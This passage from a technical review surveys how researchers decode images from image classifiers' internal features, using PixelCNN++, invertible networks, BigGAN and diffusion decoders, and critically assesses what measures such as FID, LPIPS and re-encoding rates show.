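A sample from the true posterior would have a distance of zero from the target feature vector, since the posterior contains only preimages. The samples at CONV2 don't reach zero, but they are much closer to the target than any training image. At FC3 on CIFAR-10, even the best of ten samples is further from the target than the nearest training image.

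The comparison sets a high standard for a single sample, because the nearest image is the closest match in the entire training set. But that image is still a different photograph, and its features differ from the target. If the samples' features are even further from the target, some of the variety among the samples must come from the decoder's errors and not from the classifier's invariance. This happens at the layer where the samples vary most, so their variety there probably overstates how much the classifier ignores.

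### Position and handwriting style

Nash and colleagues got their clearest result on affNIST, a set of MNIST digits randomly shifted, rotated and distorted on a larger canvas. They compared the usual convolutional network, a network with fully connected layers in place of the convolutional ones, and a network with global max-pooling after CONV2, which keeps only each filter's largest value over the whole picture.

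Global max-pooling removes nearly all information about where a digit is, so we know in advance, as we did for colour in HOG, that the digit's position should vary between samples. As expected, its position varied for the network with global pooling, while its style and rotation stayed the same. For the other two networks, its position also stayed the same.

Decoders trained on squared error gave a very blurry picture for the network with global pooling. The blur indicates that the features lack some information, but the averaging that causes it also hides the style and rotation, which the features do contain. A set of samples makes the style and rotation visible.

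| Classifier | Accuracy | Bound for FC3, without H(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98.7% | −699.55 nats |
| Convolutional with global pooling | 98.9% | −704.01 nats |
| Fully connected | 95.0% | −715.17 nats |

Nash and colleagues estimate from the first two rows that global pooling discards about 4.5 nats. That is plausible for position, since it is the information needed to pick one of about 86 equally likely places, roughly a 9 × 9 grid. But it is only 0.6% of the decoders' total loss, so a slight difference in how well the two decoders were trained could produce or hide it. The fully connected network also has a bound 11 nats below the pooled network's, even though it preserves position. The samples are stronger evidence than the 4.5 nats that pooling loses position.

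### Does training make a classifier discard information?

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby argued in 2017 that a network's layers first gain information about the input during training and then lose much of it, and that this compression helps the network handle new examples. Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that compression depended on the activation function and did not occur in networks with rectified activations.

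Nash and colleagues tested this on their MNIST classifier, which uses rectification. They trained separate decoders for its features after 0, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 updates. The bound rose and then fell during training at every layer. It was considerably higher for a classifier they deliberately overfitted by training it on only 100 digits. They concluded that compression does occur and probably matters for generalization.

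Darlow and Storkey (2020), in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, found a similar rise and fall in a larger network. They trained PixelCNN++ decoders for a 21-layer ResNet on small colour photographs. Between its peak and the end of training, the bound fell by 267 nats at one of the earlier layers they measured, 120 at a later one and 67 at the layer before classification.

The samples show which information became harder to recover. After ten passes through the training data, samples for a photograph of a horse kept the colour of the background. After 200 passes, the backgrounds and the colours of cars and trucks varied, but the objects remained recognizable. Some irrelevant details survived, such as the trees behind one truck. One of the later layers had a higher bound before training than after it, yet its samples before training were poorer pictures of their classes. As with fine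 pixel detail, the number of nats does not show whether the information is useful for recognition.

A falling bound does not prove that the classifier has discarded information. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that in many deterministic networks, including ones with leaky rectification, the true mutual information cannot depend on the weights. It is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones, because different inputs almost always produce different features. Darlow and Storkey used leaky rectification on digital images, so the true information may have changed very little while the bound fell by hundreds of nats. The classifier of Nash and colleagues used ordinary rectification and max-pooling, which can give different images identical features, so it may have discarded some information.

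Both papers measure how much information PixelCNN++ can extract, which Darlow and Storkey call "usable" information. Each of their decoders trained for about 15 days on one graphics processor and still had not converged. They also found a falling bound in an autoencoder, where every detail of the picture is relevant to the task. They suggest that the autoencoder may learn features that are easier for its own decoder to use, even if these contain less information.

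In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tested how well decoders can reconstruct small patches of a layer's input from its output. Larger decoders recovered more from layers with a narrow output, so the measured amount depends on the decoder. But the direction of the difference between trained and random layers was the same with the simplest and largest decoders in 18 of 20 cases. This gives some support to comparisons made with one decoder design, though not to the exact number of nats.

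The evidence on compression is mixed. For example, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites an MNIST experiment in which compression appeared only when training also penalized large weights.

In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided decoders by using features that are only 0 or 1. Small layers of these features have few possible patterns, so they could estimate the information in a layer by counting how often each pattern occurred. Most of their 375 networks ended training with at least 25% less information than at their peak. But the correlation between information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the task and architecture. Such compression seems to be common, but it does not always improve generalization.

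### A separate variable for what the classifier discards

Pixel-by-pixel decoders produce new variations for every sample but do not make it easy to keep the same variation while changing the features. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, added an explicit variable v for everything the classifier discards. Their decoder has two parts:

- An autoencoder compresses a picture x of 128 × 128 pixels into a code c of 128 numbers and reconstructs the picture from it. It trains on image reconstruction alone, without the classifier, so the same autoencoder can serve for many layers and classifiers.
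- An invertible network t converts the code c into v, another list of 128 numbers, in a way that depends on the features φ. For any given φ, one can run it backwards to get c from v.

To sample an image, one draws v from a standard normal distribution, runs t backwards with the target features, and decodes the resulting code. This takes one pass through each network.

Making t invertible requires a special design. Each of its 20 blocks splits the list of numbers into two halves, a and b, and changes only one half at a time:

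a′ = a · s(b, φ) + m(b, φ).

Here ordinary neural networks compute s and m. Since b is still available, one can compute s and m again and recover a = (a′ − m) / s. The block then uses a′ to change b in the same way, and a shuffle mixes the numbers before the next block.

Invertibility also makes it possible to calculate the probability of a code with the change-of-variables formula:

p(c | φ) = p(v) · |det ∂t(c | φ)/∂c|, where v = t(c | φ).

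The determinant measures how much t expands a small volume around c. If t doubles one coordinate and leaves the others alone, the same codes spread over twice the volume, so the density of v is half that of c. Multiplying by the determinant, which is 2 here, corrects for this.

With a standard normal distribution for v, the training loss for one picture is

−log p(c | φ) = ½‖t(c | φ)‖² − log |det ∂t(c | φ)/∂c| + constant.

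The squared length pulls v towards zero, while the determinant term penalizes t for shrinking everything to a point. If training succeeds completely, v follows the same normal distribution for every set of features. It then contains no information about φ, only the information needed in addition to φ to specify the code.

The fit may be imperfect. Rombach and colleagues assume that a powerful enough t can turn the normal distribution into any other, but *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (2026) notes that the special architecture of such networks can limit which distributions they represent.

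### Watching a classifier lose the colour of digits

Rombach and colleagues used this method on ColorMNIST, a set of digits with random foreground and background colours. One would expect a classifier to become invariant to the colours, which are irrelevant to the task. They used a second invertible network to convert the codes into separate groups of numbers for digit, foreground colour and background colour. They then kept v fixed, changed the features, and measured what share of the variance in each group was due to the features. This is a version of the total-variance calculation for the apples.

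| Training steps of the classifier | Digit | Background colour |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.57% | 38.44% |
| 36,000 | 36.08% | 2.76% |

Early in training, the images sampled for one feature vector showed different digits on similar backgrounds, but later they mostly showed the same digit on different backgrounds. The layer under study had become almost invariant to colour, although the classifier could have kept the colours and ignored them only in its last step.

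Fixing v also helps show how adversarial perturbations affect features. Rombach and colleagues took v from a photograph of a Siamese cat and combined it with the features of an altered copy that a ResNet classified as a mountain lion. The two photographs looked almost identical, but images decoded from successive layers looked increasingly like a mountain lion. Since v and the decoder at each layer stayed the same, the change must come from the features. It is less certain that an intermediate layer represents a lion-like cat, because the decoder turns even unusual features into typical animals.

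### FID measures realism, not faithfulness

Rombach and colleagues compared their samples with images from a new implementation of Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 decoder. They trained both models on the same animal photographs to invert AlexNet's features. They scored the images by Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) to evaluate image generators.

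To compute FID, one passes a set of real images and a set of generated images through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet. One then calculates the mean μ and the covariance Σ of Inception's features for each set. The covariance records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With r for real and g for generated images,

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^{1/2} Σ_g Σ_r^{1/2})^{1/2}),

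where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score zero. Heusel and colleagues showed that FID rises steadily as one adds blur, noise or black rectangles to the images.

| Layer of AlexNet | Invertible network | 2016 decoder |
|---|---|---|
| CONV5 | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| FC6 | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| FC7 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| FC8 (logits) | 26.4 | 36.1 |
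| Class probabilities | 27.4 | 352.6 |

The difference at FC6 is within the stated uncertainty of 0.7, but the invertible network does clearly better at FC8. The older decoder's very high score on class probabilities means it failed to produce natural pictures from them. With v sampled, a decoder doesn't have to produce one compromise between all the pictures that fit the features.

FID, however, compares the whole set of generated images with the whole set of originals, not each reconstruction with its own original, so shuffling the generated images doesn't change it. Suppose 70% of the apples in the originals are red and the rest are green. The features record each apple's colour perfectly, but a decoder ignores them and paints 70% of apples red at random. An FID computed on colour would be zero because the mean and variance of the colours would match, even though 42% of the apples would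 have the wrong colour.

In the table, the invertible network's FID rises only from 23.6 to 27.4 between CONV5 and the class probabilities, although the probabilities hold far less information about the picture. The autoencoder and the samples of v supply realistic detail at every depth, so a good FID at FC8 is no evidence that FC8 encodes that detail. Re-encoding the samples, as Nash and colleagues did, would test more directly whether they fit the features.

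A lower FID also does not always mean that the individual images look better. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, examined an image generator whose FID rose when it took more steps, even though a measure of single-image quality improved. About two-thirds of the increase came from one direction in Inception's features, which distinguishes cluttered scenes from simple ones. The better images had simpler compositions than the reference photographs, which raised the FID.

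### What a code of 128 numbers can show

The autoencoder represents a 128 × 128 pixel image, which has 49,152 colour values, with a code of 128 numbers. The samples can show only what this code and its decoder can express. If a layer's features record the pattern of a leopard's spots but the code cannot, no sample will reproduce the pattern. The layer will then seem to have discarded it, even though the loss occurred in the autoencoder.

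The opposite mistake can also happen if the autoencoder draws some detail the same way for every code. The detail then stays constant across samples and looks like something the features encode. Both errors are more likely for details to which classifiers are insensitive, because the autoencoder's training loss compares images using the features of VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. A simple control is to pass the original image through the autoencoder alone. If the result lacks a detail, the absence of that detail from the samples is not evidence about the classifier.

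PixelCNN++ avoids this bottleneck because it assigns probabilities directly to pixels. Rombach and colleagues' loss only measures how well t predicts codes, so it does not directly give a bound for the original pixels. However, their method is much faster and works on larger pictures.

### Glasses in a face-recognition network

Rombach and colleagues next studied FaceNet, which converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers so that pictures of the same person end up close together. It is not a classifier in the usual sense. For each of several layers, they drew 250 samples for each of 100 faces and measured how much the samples varied.

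The variation among samples grew roughly exponentially with layer depth. Samples from deeper layers showed the same face in more varied poses, as expected of a network meant to recognize people from different angles. But glasses remained visible at every layer, both in the average of the samples and in a map of where the samples varied.

The prior is unlikely to explain this, because most of the celebrity photographs used to train the decoder show people without glasses. A decoder relying on typical faces would usually leave them out. As with the blue apple, an unusual detail that survives is better evidence of what the feature vector encodes than a typical detail is.

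If a detail stays the same across the sampled images, the features record it, but this doesn't show how much the detail affects the network's output. To test this, Rombach and colleagues changed one attribute of a face at a time and passed the edited pictures through FaceNet. They tried six attributes, including hair colour, age and smile, and found that FaceNet's output was particularly sensitive to gender and glasses. They infer that FaceNet may fail to identify people who have put on glasses.

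This second experiment is stronger because it measured FaceNet's response instead of relying on a decoder's estimate of its features. The result still depends on the quality of the edits. Changing the gender, for example, also changed hair length, so the response may not be due to gender alone. The experiment also measured distances between outputs, and a larger distance does not necessarily mean a wrong identification.

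### Texture and shape in ResNet-50

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued that ImageNet classifiers rely mainly on texture, such as fur or elephant skin, while people rely on shape. When they made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, classifiers tended to choose the texture's class. Training classifiers on stylized ImageNet photographs, in which the natural textures had been replaced, made them favour shape.

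Rombach and colleagues looked for this texture bias in two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on stylized ones. They inverted the features from the layer just before the logits. For the ordinary classifier, the decoder produced convincing pictures of the corresponding object from a patch of pure texture, but unrecognizable pictures from stylized photographs. The classifier trained on stylized photographs showed the reverse pattern, and even sketches led to pictures of the right kind of object.

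For this experiment they replaced the autoencoder with BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, and trained t only on images BigGAN had generated. BigGAN draws whole objects and is poor at drawing plain patches of texture. So when a patch of elephant skin produces an image of an elephant, the legs and trunk come from the prior, while the features determine that the object is an elephant rather than a clock or a boat. The texture patches were also unlike anything t had been trained on, so the samples cannot be a reliable estimate of the true posterior for them.

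The difference between the two classifiers is better evidence than either set of pictures, because the generator was the same for both. It indicates that the ordinary classifier's features respond more to these texture patches than the other classifier's do, but it does not establish that the ordinary classifier relies mainly on texture in ordinary photographs, a claim that recent work disputes.

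In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from photographs. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes and leaves texture intact. They conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape. They also point out that the textures in the original test contained colours and parts of outlines, and covered the background as well as the object.

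Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture the original test images were meant to show. Agreement on texture was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.80 for a new set of images with clearer textures. If a "texture" patch also contains recognizable parts of an elephant, and a decoder turns it into an elephant, the result cannot show whether the classifier used the texture or those parts.

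## Reconstructing images from class scores with a conditional GAN

Rombach and colleagues used a pretrained BigGAN with fixed weights to produce realistic pictures. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), Piotr Teterwak, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues instead trained a decoder based on BigGAN's design. The decoder turns the 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier into a picture of 64 × 64 pixels. Logits are hard to invert because a classifier could label all its training pictures correctly with logits that encode nothing except the class. Most of the experiments compare two copies of ResNet-152, a 152-layer classifier, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Adversarial training was already known to make features easier to invert by gradient search.

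### How the logits control the generator

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which generates images of a requested class. It is a conditional GAN, so its generator and discriminator both receive extra information, in this case the class label. Teterwak and colleagues replaced the label with the logits.

The generator starts from 120 random numbers z, which a linear layer turns into a 4 × 4 grid with 1,536 channels. Four blocks of layers then double the width and height of the grid until it reaches 64 × 64. The logits ℓ enter through the normalization layers inside these blocks. For a value h in channel c, such a layer computes

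h′ = γ_c(ℓ, z) · (h − μ_c)/σ_c + β_c(ℓ, z),

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of that channel. In ordinary batch normalization, the gain γ and the bias β are constants learned in training. In BigGAN they are linear functions of the condition and of a portion of the noise. Suppose a normalized value is 1.5. A gain of 2 and a bias of −1 turn it into 2, while a gain of 0.1 and no bias turn it into 0.15, which nearly switches the channel off.

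The same gain applies at every position in the grid, so the logits can only strengthen or weaken whole patterns. They can't directly place a red patch on the left, but they can strengthen a pattern that has one. Each photograph gets its own gains from its logits, whereas class labels would give all goldfish the same gains apart from differences due to the noise.

### A discriminator that judges pairs

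The discriminator receives a picture together with a set of logits. Real pairs consist of a photograph and its own logits, and generated pairs consist of a reconstruction and the logits it came from. Miyato and Koyama (2018), in *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, derived the form of this discriminator by splitting the best possible score into two parts:

log [p_real(x, ℓ) / p_gen(x, ℓ)] = log [p_real(x) / p_gen(x)] + log [p_real(ℓ | x) / p_gen(ℓ | x)].

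The first part depends only on whether x looks like a photograph. The second depends on whether these logits belong with this picture. In the network, the two parts become

D(x, ℓ) = ψ(u(x)) + ℓᵀ V u(x),

where u(x) is a list of features that the discriminator computes from the picture, ψ turns them into a realism score, and the matrix V is learned. The last term is an inner product, or "projection", which is large when the picture's features line up with the logits.

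Suppose the logits contain information about an apple's colour, but the generator makes every apple red. A discriminator that received only images could not detect this error from any single image. If it also receives each image's logits, it can learn that the logits of green apples never accompany a red apple in the real data.

For continuous conditions such as logits, Miyato and Koyama derive the inner product by assuming that the condition varies around a predicted value, with the same Gaussian spread for real and generated pairs. A classifier breaks this assumption because it assigns each photograph exact logits. The fit term is therefore an approximation here and may miss some mismatches.

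Training uses the hinge loss. The discriminator minimizes

E[max(0, 1 − D(x, ℓ))] + E[max(0, 1 + D(G(ℓ, z), ℓ))],

so it gains nothing more from a real pair once the score exceeds 1, or from a generated pair once the score is below −1. The generator minimizes −E[D(G(ℓ, z), ℓ)]. This is the only loss. Dosovitskiy and Brox had found a feature loss essential for inverting AlexNet, but the projection discriminator already penalizes pictures that don't fit the logits.

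If training succeeded completely, generated pairs of images and logits would have the same distribution as real pairs, and the reconstructions for given logits would be samples from the posterior. The classifier would then map every reconstruction back to those logits, so re-encoding the reconstructions directly tests how far the decoder falls short.

### Weak decoders or invented detail?

Earlier reconstructions from logits were blurry or distorted. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to decoders too weak to extract what the logits contained. A viewer might briefly mistake their own reconstructions from the robust classifier for the originals.

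The opposite reading is that a stronger decoder only adds more invented detail. Blau and Michaeli point out that an algorithm could achieve perfect realism by returning random photographs unrelated to the originals. They also prove that, for any measure of distance from the original, more realism reduces accuracy beyond some limit. A decoder far from that limit can improve both at once, so we can't tell from greater realism alone which reading is right.

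The same dispute exists over probes, the small networks that researchers train to read a property from a layer's features. As Spiridonov and colleagues describe it, some researchers prefer the simplest possible probe, so that any success is due to the features, while others want the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates how much information the features contain. Image decoders add a complication because they must fill in every pixel, even when they have no information about it.

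Probes can test what information logits contain without generating an image. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) studied three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They asked for one-word answers to questions such as "is there a blue sphere in the image?" and trained linear probes on the logits for the first word of the answer. Probes on the "yes" and "no" logits mostly detected things that affected the answer, such as noise added to the image. Probes on more of the highest logits could also predict the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned, and to some degree the properties of other objects.

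A probe's answer is either right or wrong, so realistic texture can't hide a bad guess as it can in a generated image. These models have logits for words instead of 1,000 image classes, so the result does not carry over directly to ResNet-152. But it makes it less surprising that scores computed for one purpose retain other visual details.

### What four people preferred

Teterwak and colleagues asked four people to choose between paired reconstructions, with 64 pairs in each comparison. The participants preferred the new decoder to Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 decoder in 87.5% of choices, and reconstructions from the robust classifier to those from the standard one in 76.5%.

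These percentages are shares of choices, not of people. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points over 64 choices, so chance is unlikely to explain either result. Four people are too few to show how much viewers differ. A more serious limitation is that a sharp, natural picture can win such a comparison even if some of its details are wrong. The 87.5% therefore supports the claim that the new decoder is better, but we can't tell from it whether the decoder recovers more of the original image or invents more convincing details.

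The second comparison is more informative about the classifiers, because the decoder design was the same for both. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) obtained a similar result with a much simpler decoder. They trained it to invert CONV5 of a standard and a robust AlexNet, and limited it to a mirror image of AlexNet's layers so that any improvement would not come from a more powerful generator.

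They measured pixel error by PSNR, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the squared maximum pixel value to the mean squared error. Higher PSNR is better. They also used LPIPS, a distance between images for which lower is better.

| Decoder's training loss | PSNR, standard | PSNR, robust | LPIPS, standard | LPIPS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 17.6 | 19.9 | 0.624 | 0.596 |
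| Pixel and feature | 14.5 | 17.2 | 0.713 | 0.601 |
| Pixel, feature and adversarial | 15.1 | 17.2 | 0.547 | 0.567 |

The first row gives the fairest comparison. In the other two, the feature loss uses the classifier under study, so the two decoders have different training goals. The gain of 2.3 in the first row corresponds to about 42% less squared error. With all three losses, the robust classifier still has better PSNR but slightly worse LPIPS.

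The robust version of VGG-16 again gave better reconstructions, with a gain of 2.7 in PSNR, although its classification accuracy was only 48.7%, compared with 65.0% for the non-robust version. The robust features may contain more information about the image, or they may only store it in a form that is easier to decode. Results from a simple decoder can't show which explanation is right, and using BigGAN only partly solves this problem.

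### Why LPIPS slightly favoured the older decoder

Teterwak and colleagues also used LPIPS to compare their reconstructions with those of the 2016 decoder, and the older decoder scored slightly better. This conflicts with what people preferred, although LPIPS was designed to match human judgments.

*LPIPS* stands for "learned perceptual image patch similarity". It passes both images through a network such as AlexNet and compares their features at several layers:

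d(x, x̂) = Σ_k average over positions of ‖w_k ⊙ (a_k(x) − a_k(x̂))‖².

Here a_k(x) is the list of features at one position in layer k, rescaled to length 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The weights w_k set how much each channel counts. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Richard Zhang and colleagues fitted these weights to human judgements. People saw a 64 × 64 pixel patch and two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original, usually in about three seconds. The researchers used small patches so that people would judge low-level similarity rather than what the picture showed.

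The 2016 decoder has an advantage on this measure because its feature loss is very similar to LPIPS. The BigGAN decoder had no loss that compared its output with the original.

LPIPS also penalizes any decoder that samples. It is a squared distance between weighted features, so the arithmetic behind Blau and Michaeli's factor of two applies to it. A random draw from the true posterior has, on average, twice the LPIPS distance of an image whose features equal the posterior average, if such an image exists. For example, if the logits do not record whether a dog faces left or right, a sampler gets the direction wrong half the time. LPIPS compares features position by position, so it counts a mirrored dog as a large error, though a person might still call it a good reconstruction.

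The only numerical comparison with the original images therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that BigGAN extracts more from the logits, and the human comparison can't replace this measurement.

### Reconstructions that change class

Teterwak and colleagues took 500 pictures from 50 ImageNet classes, passed the reconstructions back through the classifier, and counted how often a reconstruction received the same class as its original. This re-encoding test is easier for the decoder than matching the original picture.

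| Original picture | Robust classifier | Standard classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 54% | 49.3% |
| Misclassified | 35% | 29.9% |

These rates are far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, but samples from the true posterior would score 100%. About half of the reconstructions lose their class, even for originals that the classifier recognized. The logits certainly contain the class, since the largest logit identifies it, so these failures must come from the decoder, BigGAN.

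Some of the changes may be small. Many ImageNet classes are dog breeds, and a viewer would probably accept a reconstructed terrier with the ears of a similar terrier breed. Pictures can therefore look faithful and still fail the test, because people check the overall scene, the colours and the kind of object, while the class can depend on details they overlook. If the decoder gets those details wrong, other fine details in the same pictures are suspect too.

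The gap between 54% and 49.3% is too small to be strong evidence about adversarial training. Even if all 500 pictures counted towards each figure, the standard error of the difference between two independent samples would be about 3 percentage points. The gap between correctly classified and misclassified originals is much larger. Misclassified pictures probably tend to have several logits close to the top, so a small decoding error can change which one is largest.

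A high rate would not prove that the pictures are faithful either. *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs ImageNet pictures from 1,000 logits with two methods, its own and one guided by the classifier's gradient. It measures how many of the target's five most likely classes an independent classifier also finds in the reconstruction. The gradient-guided method reached about 71% and the paper's own method 49%, but many of the gradient-guided pictures got the right class without showing the object. Miyato and Koyama had warned of a related problem in training, where a generator rewarded by a classifier may learn to draw whatever is easiest to classify. When they tried such a method on 1,000 classes, it ended up producing only one image per class for most of them.

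So one could probably raise the 54% by adding a loss for the correct class, but the reconstructions would not necessarily become more accurate.

### New noise, same logits

Keeping the logits fixed and drawing new noise gives several reconstructions of one photograph. The noise had no effect on the 2016 decoder's output because the pixel and feature losses penalized variety. The BigGAN decoder uses neither loss, and its reconstructions vary. Teterwak and colleagues found mostly small changes in shape, pose, size and position, with more variation for the standard classifier than for the robust one. They conclude that the classifier has discarded these properties, since the decoder produces all the versions as plausible reconstructions from the same logits.

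The decoder often mirrored a picture left to right, so that a dog's body appeared sometimes to the left of its face and sometimes to the right. This suggests that the logits do not encode left-right orientation. The decoder did not turn pictures upside down, but that does not show that the logits encode which way is up.

Mirrored scenes are about as common in photographs as the originals, so if the logits don't distinguish them, the posterior includes both and a good decoder should generate both. Upside-down dogs are rare, so nearly all samples would show upright dogs whether or not the logits contain information about vertical orientation.

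Even the mirror flips could partly be due to the decoder failing to use information about left-right orientation that the logits do contain. Flipping the photograph and checking whether its logits change would test this directly, without a decoder.

Details that stay the same from sample to sample are harder to interpret, because the discriminator evaluates one pair at a time and may not penalize a lack of variety. Teterwak and colleagues note that the decoder may miss subtle invariances if the discriminator has not learned to detect that kind of variation. Brock and colleagues found that drawing BigGAN's noise from a narrower range than in training made individual images look better but more alike. Doing the same with a decoder would make the logits seem to determine more than they do.

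Brock and colleagues also found that BigGAN's discriminators correctly classified over 98% of training photographs as real, but only 50–55% of validation photographs, which is close to guessing. The discriminators had memorized the training set, so a good reconstruction of a training photograph could be partly due to memorization. A decoder like this one can therefore be tested fairly only on photographs kept out of training.

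### Misclassified and altered photographs

Teterwak and colleagues found that reconstructions of misclassified ImageNet pictures usually did not show the wrong object and looked about as faithful as the others. A decoder that simply drew a typical member of the winning class would have shown the wrong object, so the logits must hold visual information beyond that class. This fits Dosovitskiy and Brox's finding that setting the five largest logits to zero changed the reconstructions little.

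Teterwak and colleagues infer that such mistakes come from badly placed boundaries between classes rather than from features that misrepresent the picture, but their evidence does not establish this. The decoder may have learned to combine the scores in ways that the classifier does not, and with a re-encoding rate of 35% or less, the reconstructions usually fail to reproduce the classifier's mistake.

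They also altered photographs with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classification error. They picked examples that fooled both classifiers. Reconstructions from the robust classifier kept their shapes and visual elements despite the wrong class. With the standard classifier, some content changed; for example, a fire engine changed colour and shape. Each decoder was the same before and after the attack, so these changes came from the logits. Reconstructions from the altered logits are less reliable, because those logits may be unlike any used to train the decoder.

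### Rotated animals and unfamiliar pictures

Images unlike the training photographs are a harder test because what the decoder learned from those photographs can hinder a correct reconstruction. Teterwak and colleagues rotated photographs by 90 degrees, reconstructed them from the robust classifier's logits, and rotated the results back for comparison. Textures such as background brush survived fairly well, but animals were badly distorted.

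Animals in ImageNet are nearly always upright, whereas brush looks much the same from any side. The decoder seems to draw animals well largely because it was trained on upright ones. Part of the correct anatomy in its reconstructions of upright animals must come from that training, so those reconstructions are weaker evidence of what the logits contain. The test does not show that the logits lack the shape of a sideways animal, because the rotated images were unlike the training data of both the classifier and the decoder. Training a new decoder on rotated photographs while leaving the classifier unchanged could separate the two effects. If the new decoder reconstructed sideways animals well, that would show that the logits contained their shape.

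Using classifiers and decoders trained only on ImageNet, Teterwak and colleagues reconstructed small photographs from CIFAR-100, handwritten digits from MNIST and clothes from FashionMNIST. The robust classifier gave much better results than the standard one. A decoder that relied on typical ImageNet photographs would not produce a particular handwritten digit, so where the digit is recognizable, its shape must have come from the logits, like the colour of the blue apple. The standard classifier's poor results are harder to interpret, because its logits may lack the shape or its decoder may be unable to reconstruct images from such unusual logits.

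### Changing the logits directly

Adding the same constant to all 1,000 logits leaves every class probability unchanged, because the softmax cancels the constant. Training on classification therefore does not require the classifier to store any information in the overall level of the logits. Yet when Teterwak and colleagues shifted the robust classifier's logits in this way, with the noise fixed, the reconstructions changed, mainly in contrast and sharpness.

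This could have been an artifact of the decoder, so they tested it without one. They changed the brightness of real photographs, computed the new logits, and looked for the constant that best mapped them back to the original logits. The constant rose steadily with brightness for the robust classifier, but rose and then fell for the standard one. A similar test with sharpness found a link in both classifiers, which was much stronger in the robust one. These tests confirmed that the level of the logits carries information about the image that the class probabilities cannot contain.

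Multiplying the robust classifier's logits by factors from about 0.5 to 2 also changed almost only contrast and sharpness, which suggests that the ratios between the logits encode the content. For the standard classifier, this scaling also changed the content slightly.

Adding random noise to the logits changed the content of the reconstructions, much more for the standard classifier than for the robust one. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the standard classifier's logits lie closer together, so the same noise moves them further towards those of another picture. They measured the average distance from a picture's logits to the class average over ten classes, and found 42.33 for the standard classifier and 43.78 for the robust one. This difference of about 3% seems too small to explain such a visible effect, which may instead come from how sensitive each decoder is to errors in its input.

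## Diffusion models as decoders

After 2020, GANs such as BigGAN faced competition from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that such models can produce high-quality images. To train one, the researchers mix a photograph x with random noise ε, giving x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε. As the step number t goes from 1 to 1,000, ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 (a nearly clean photograph) to almost 0 (nearly pure noise). A network ε_θ receives x_t and t and learns to predict the noise, with squared error as the loss. To make a new picture, one starts from pure noise and, at each of the 1,000 steps, subtracts a small part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise. The model becomes a decoder if the network also receives a set of features φ and predicts ε_θ(x_t,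 t, φ).

Squared error made the 2015 decoders' images blurry, but it does not blur a diffusion model's final image. Suppose the features record an apple but not its colour. At the start, the best prediction of the clean image is the average of red and green apples. The model moves only slightly towards this average and adds fresh noise, which may tint the apple red. The next prediction is the average of the apples that fit this slightly reddish image, so it is redder, and by the last steps only red apples fit. Another run may end with a green apple.

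The diffusion training loss measures only the error in the predicted noise. It does not compare the generated image's features with the target features, so they are not guaranteed to match.

### RCDM and self-supervised networks

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) trained a decoder of this kind, the "representation-conditioned diffusion model" (RCDM), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*. Its input is the 2,048 features that a ResNet-50 produces by averaging its last grid over all positions (average pooling). A fully connected layer reduces them to 512 numbers, which control the normalization layers much as the logits did in the BigGAN decoder.

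The rest of the design comes from Dhariwal and Nichol's *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). They also used a classifier's gradient to push each step towards a chosen class, which gave better images but less variety. Bordes and colleagues left out the gradient because it requires labels and a classifier retrained on noisy images. Leaving it out also keeps the samples varied, which helps with interpretation.

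Bordes and colleagues mainly wanted to study self-supervised networks, which learn without class labels. The ones they chose are trained to compute similar features for altered copies of the same photograph, such as cropped, recoloured or greyscale versions. During training, a small network called the projector processes the output of the main network, or backbone, and the loss is applied to the projector's output. Researchers usually discard the projector afterwards and use the backbone's features, which work better for classification.

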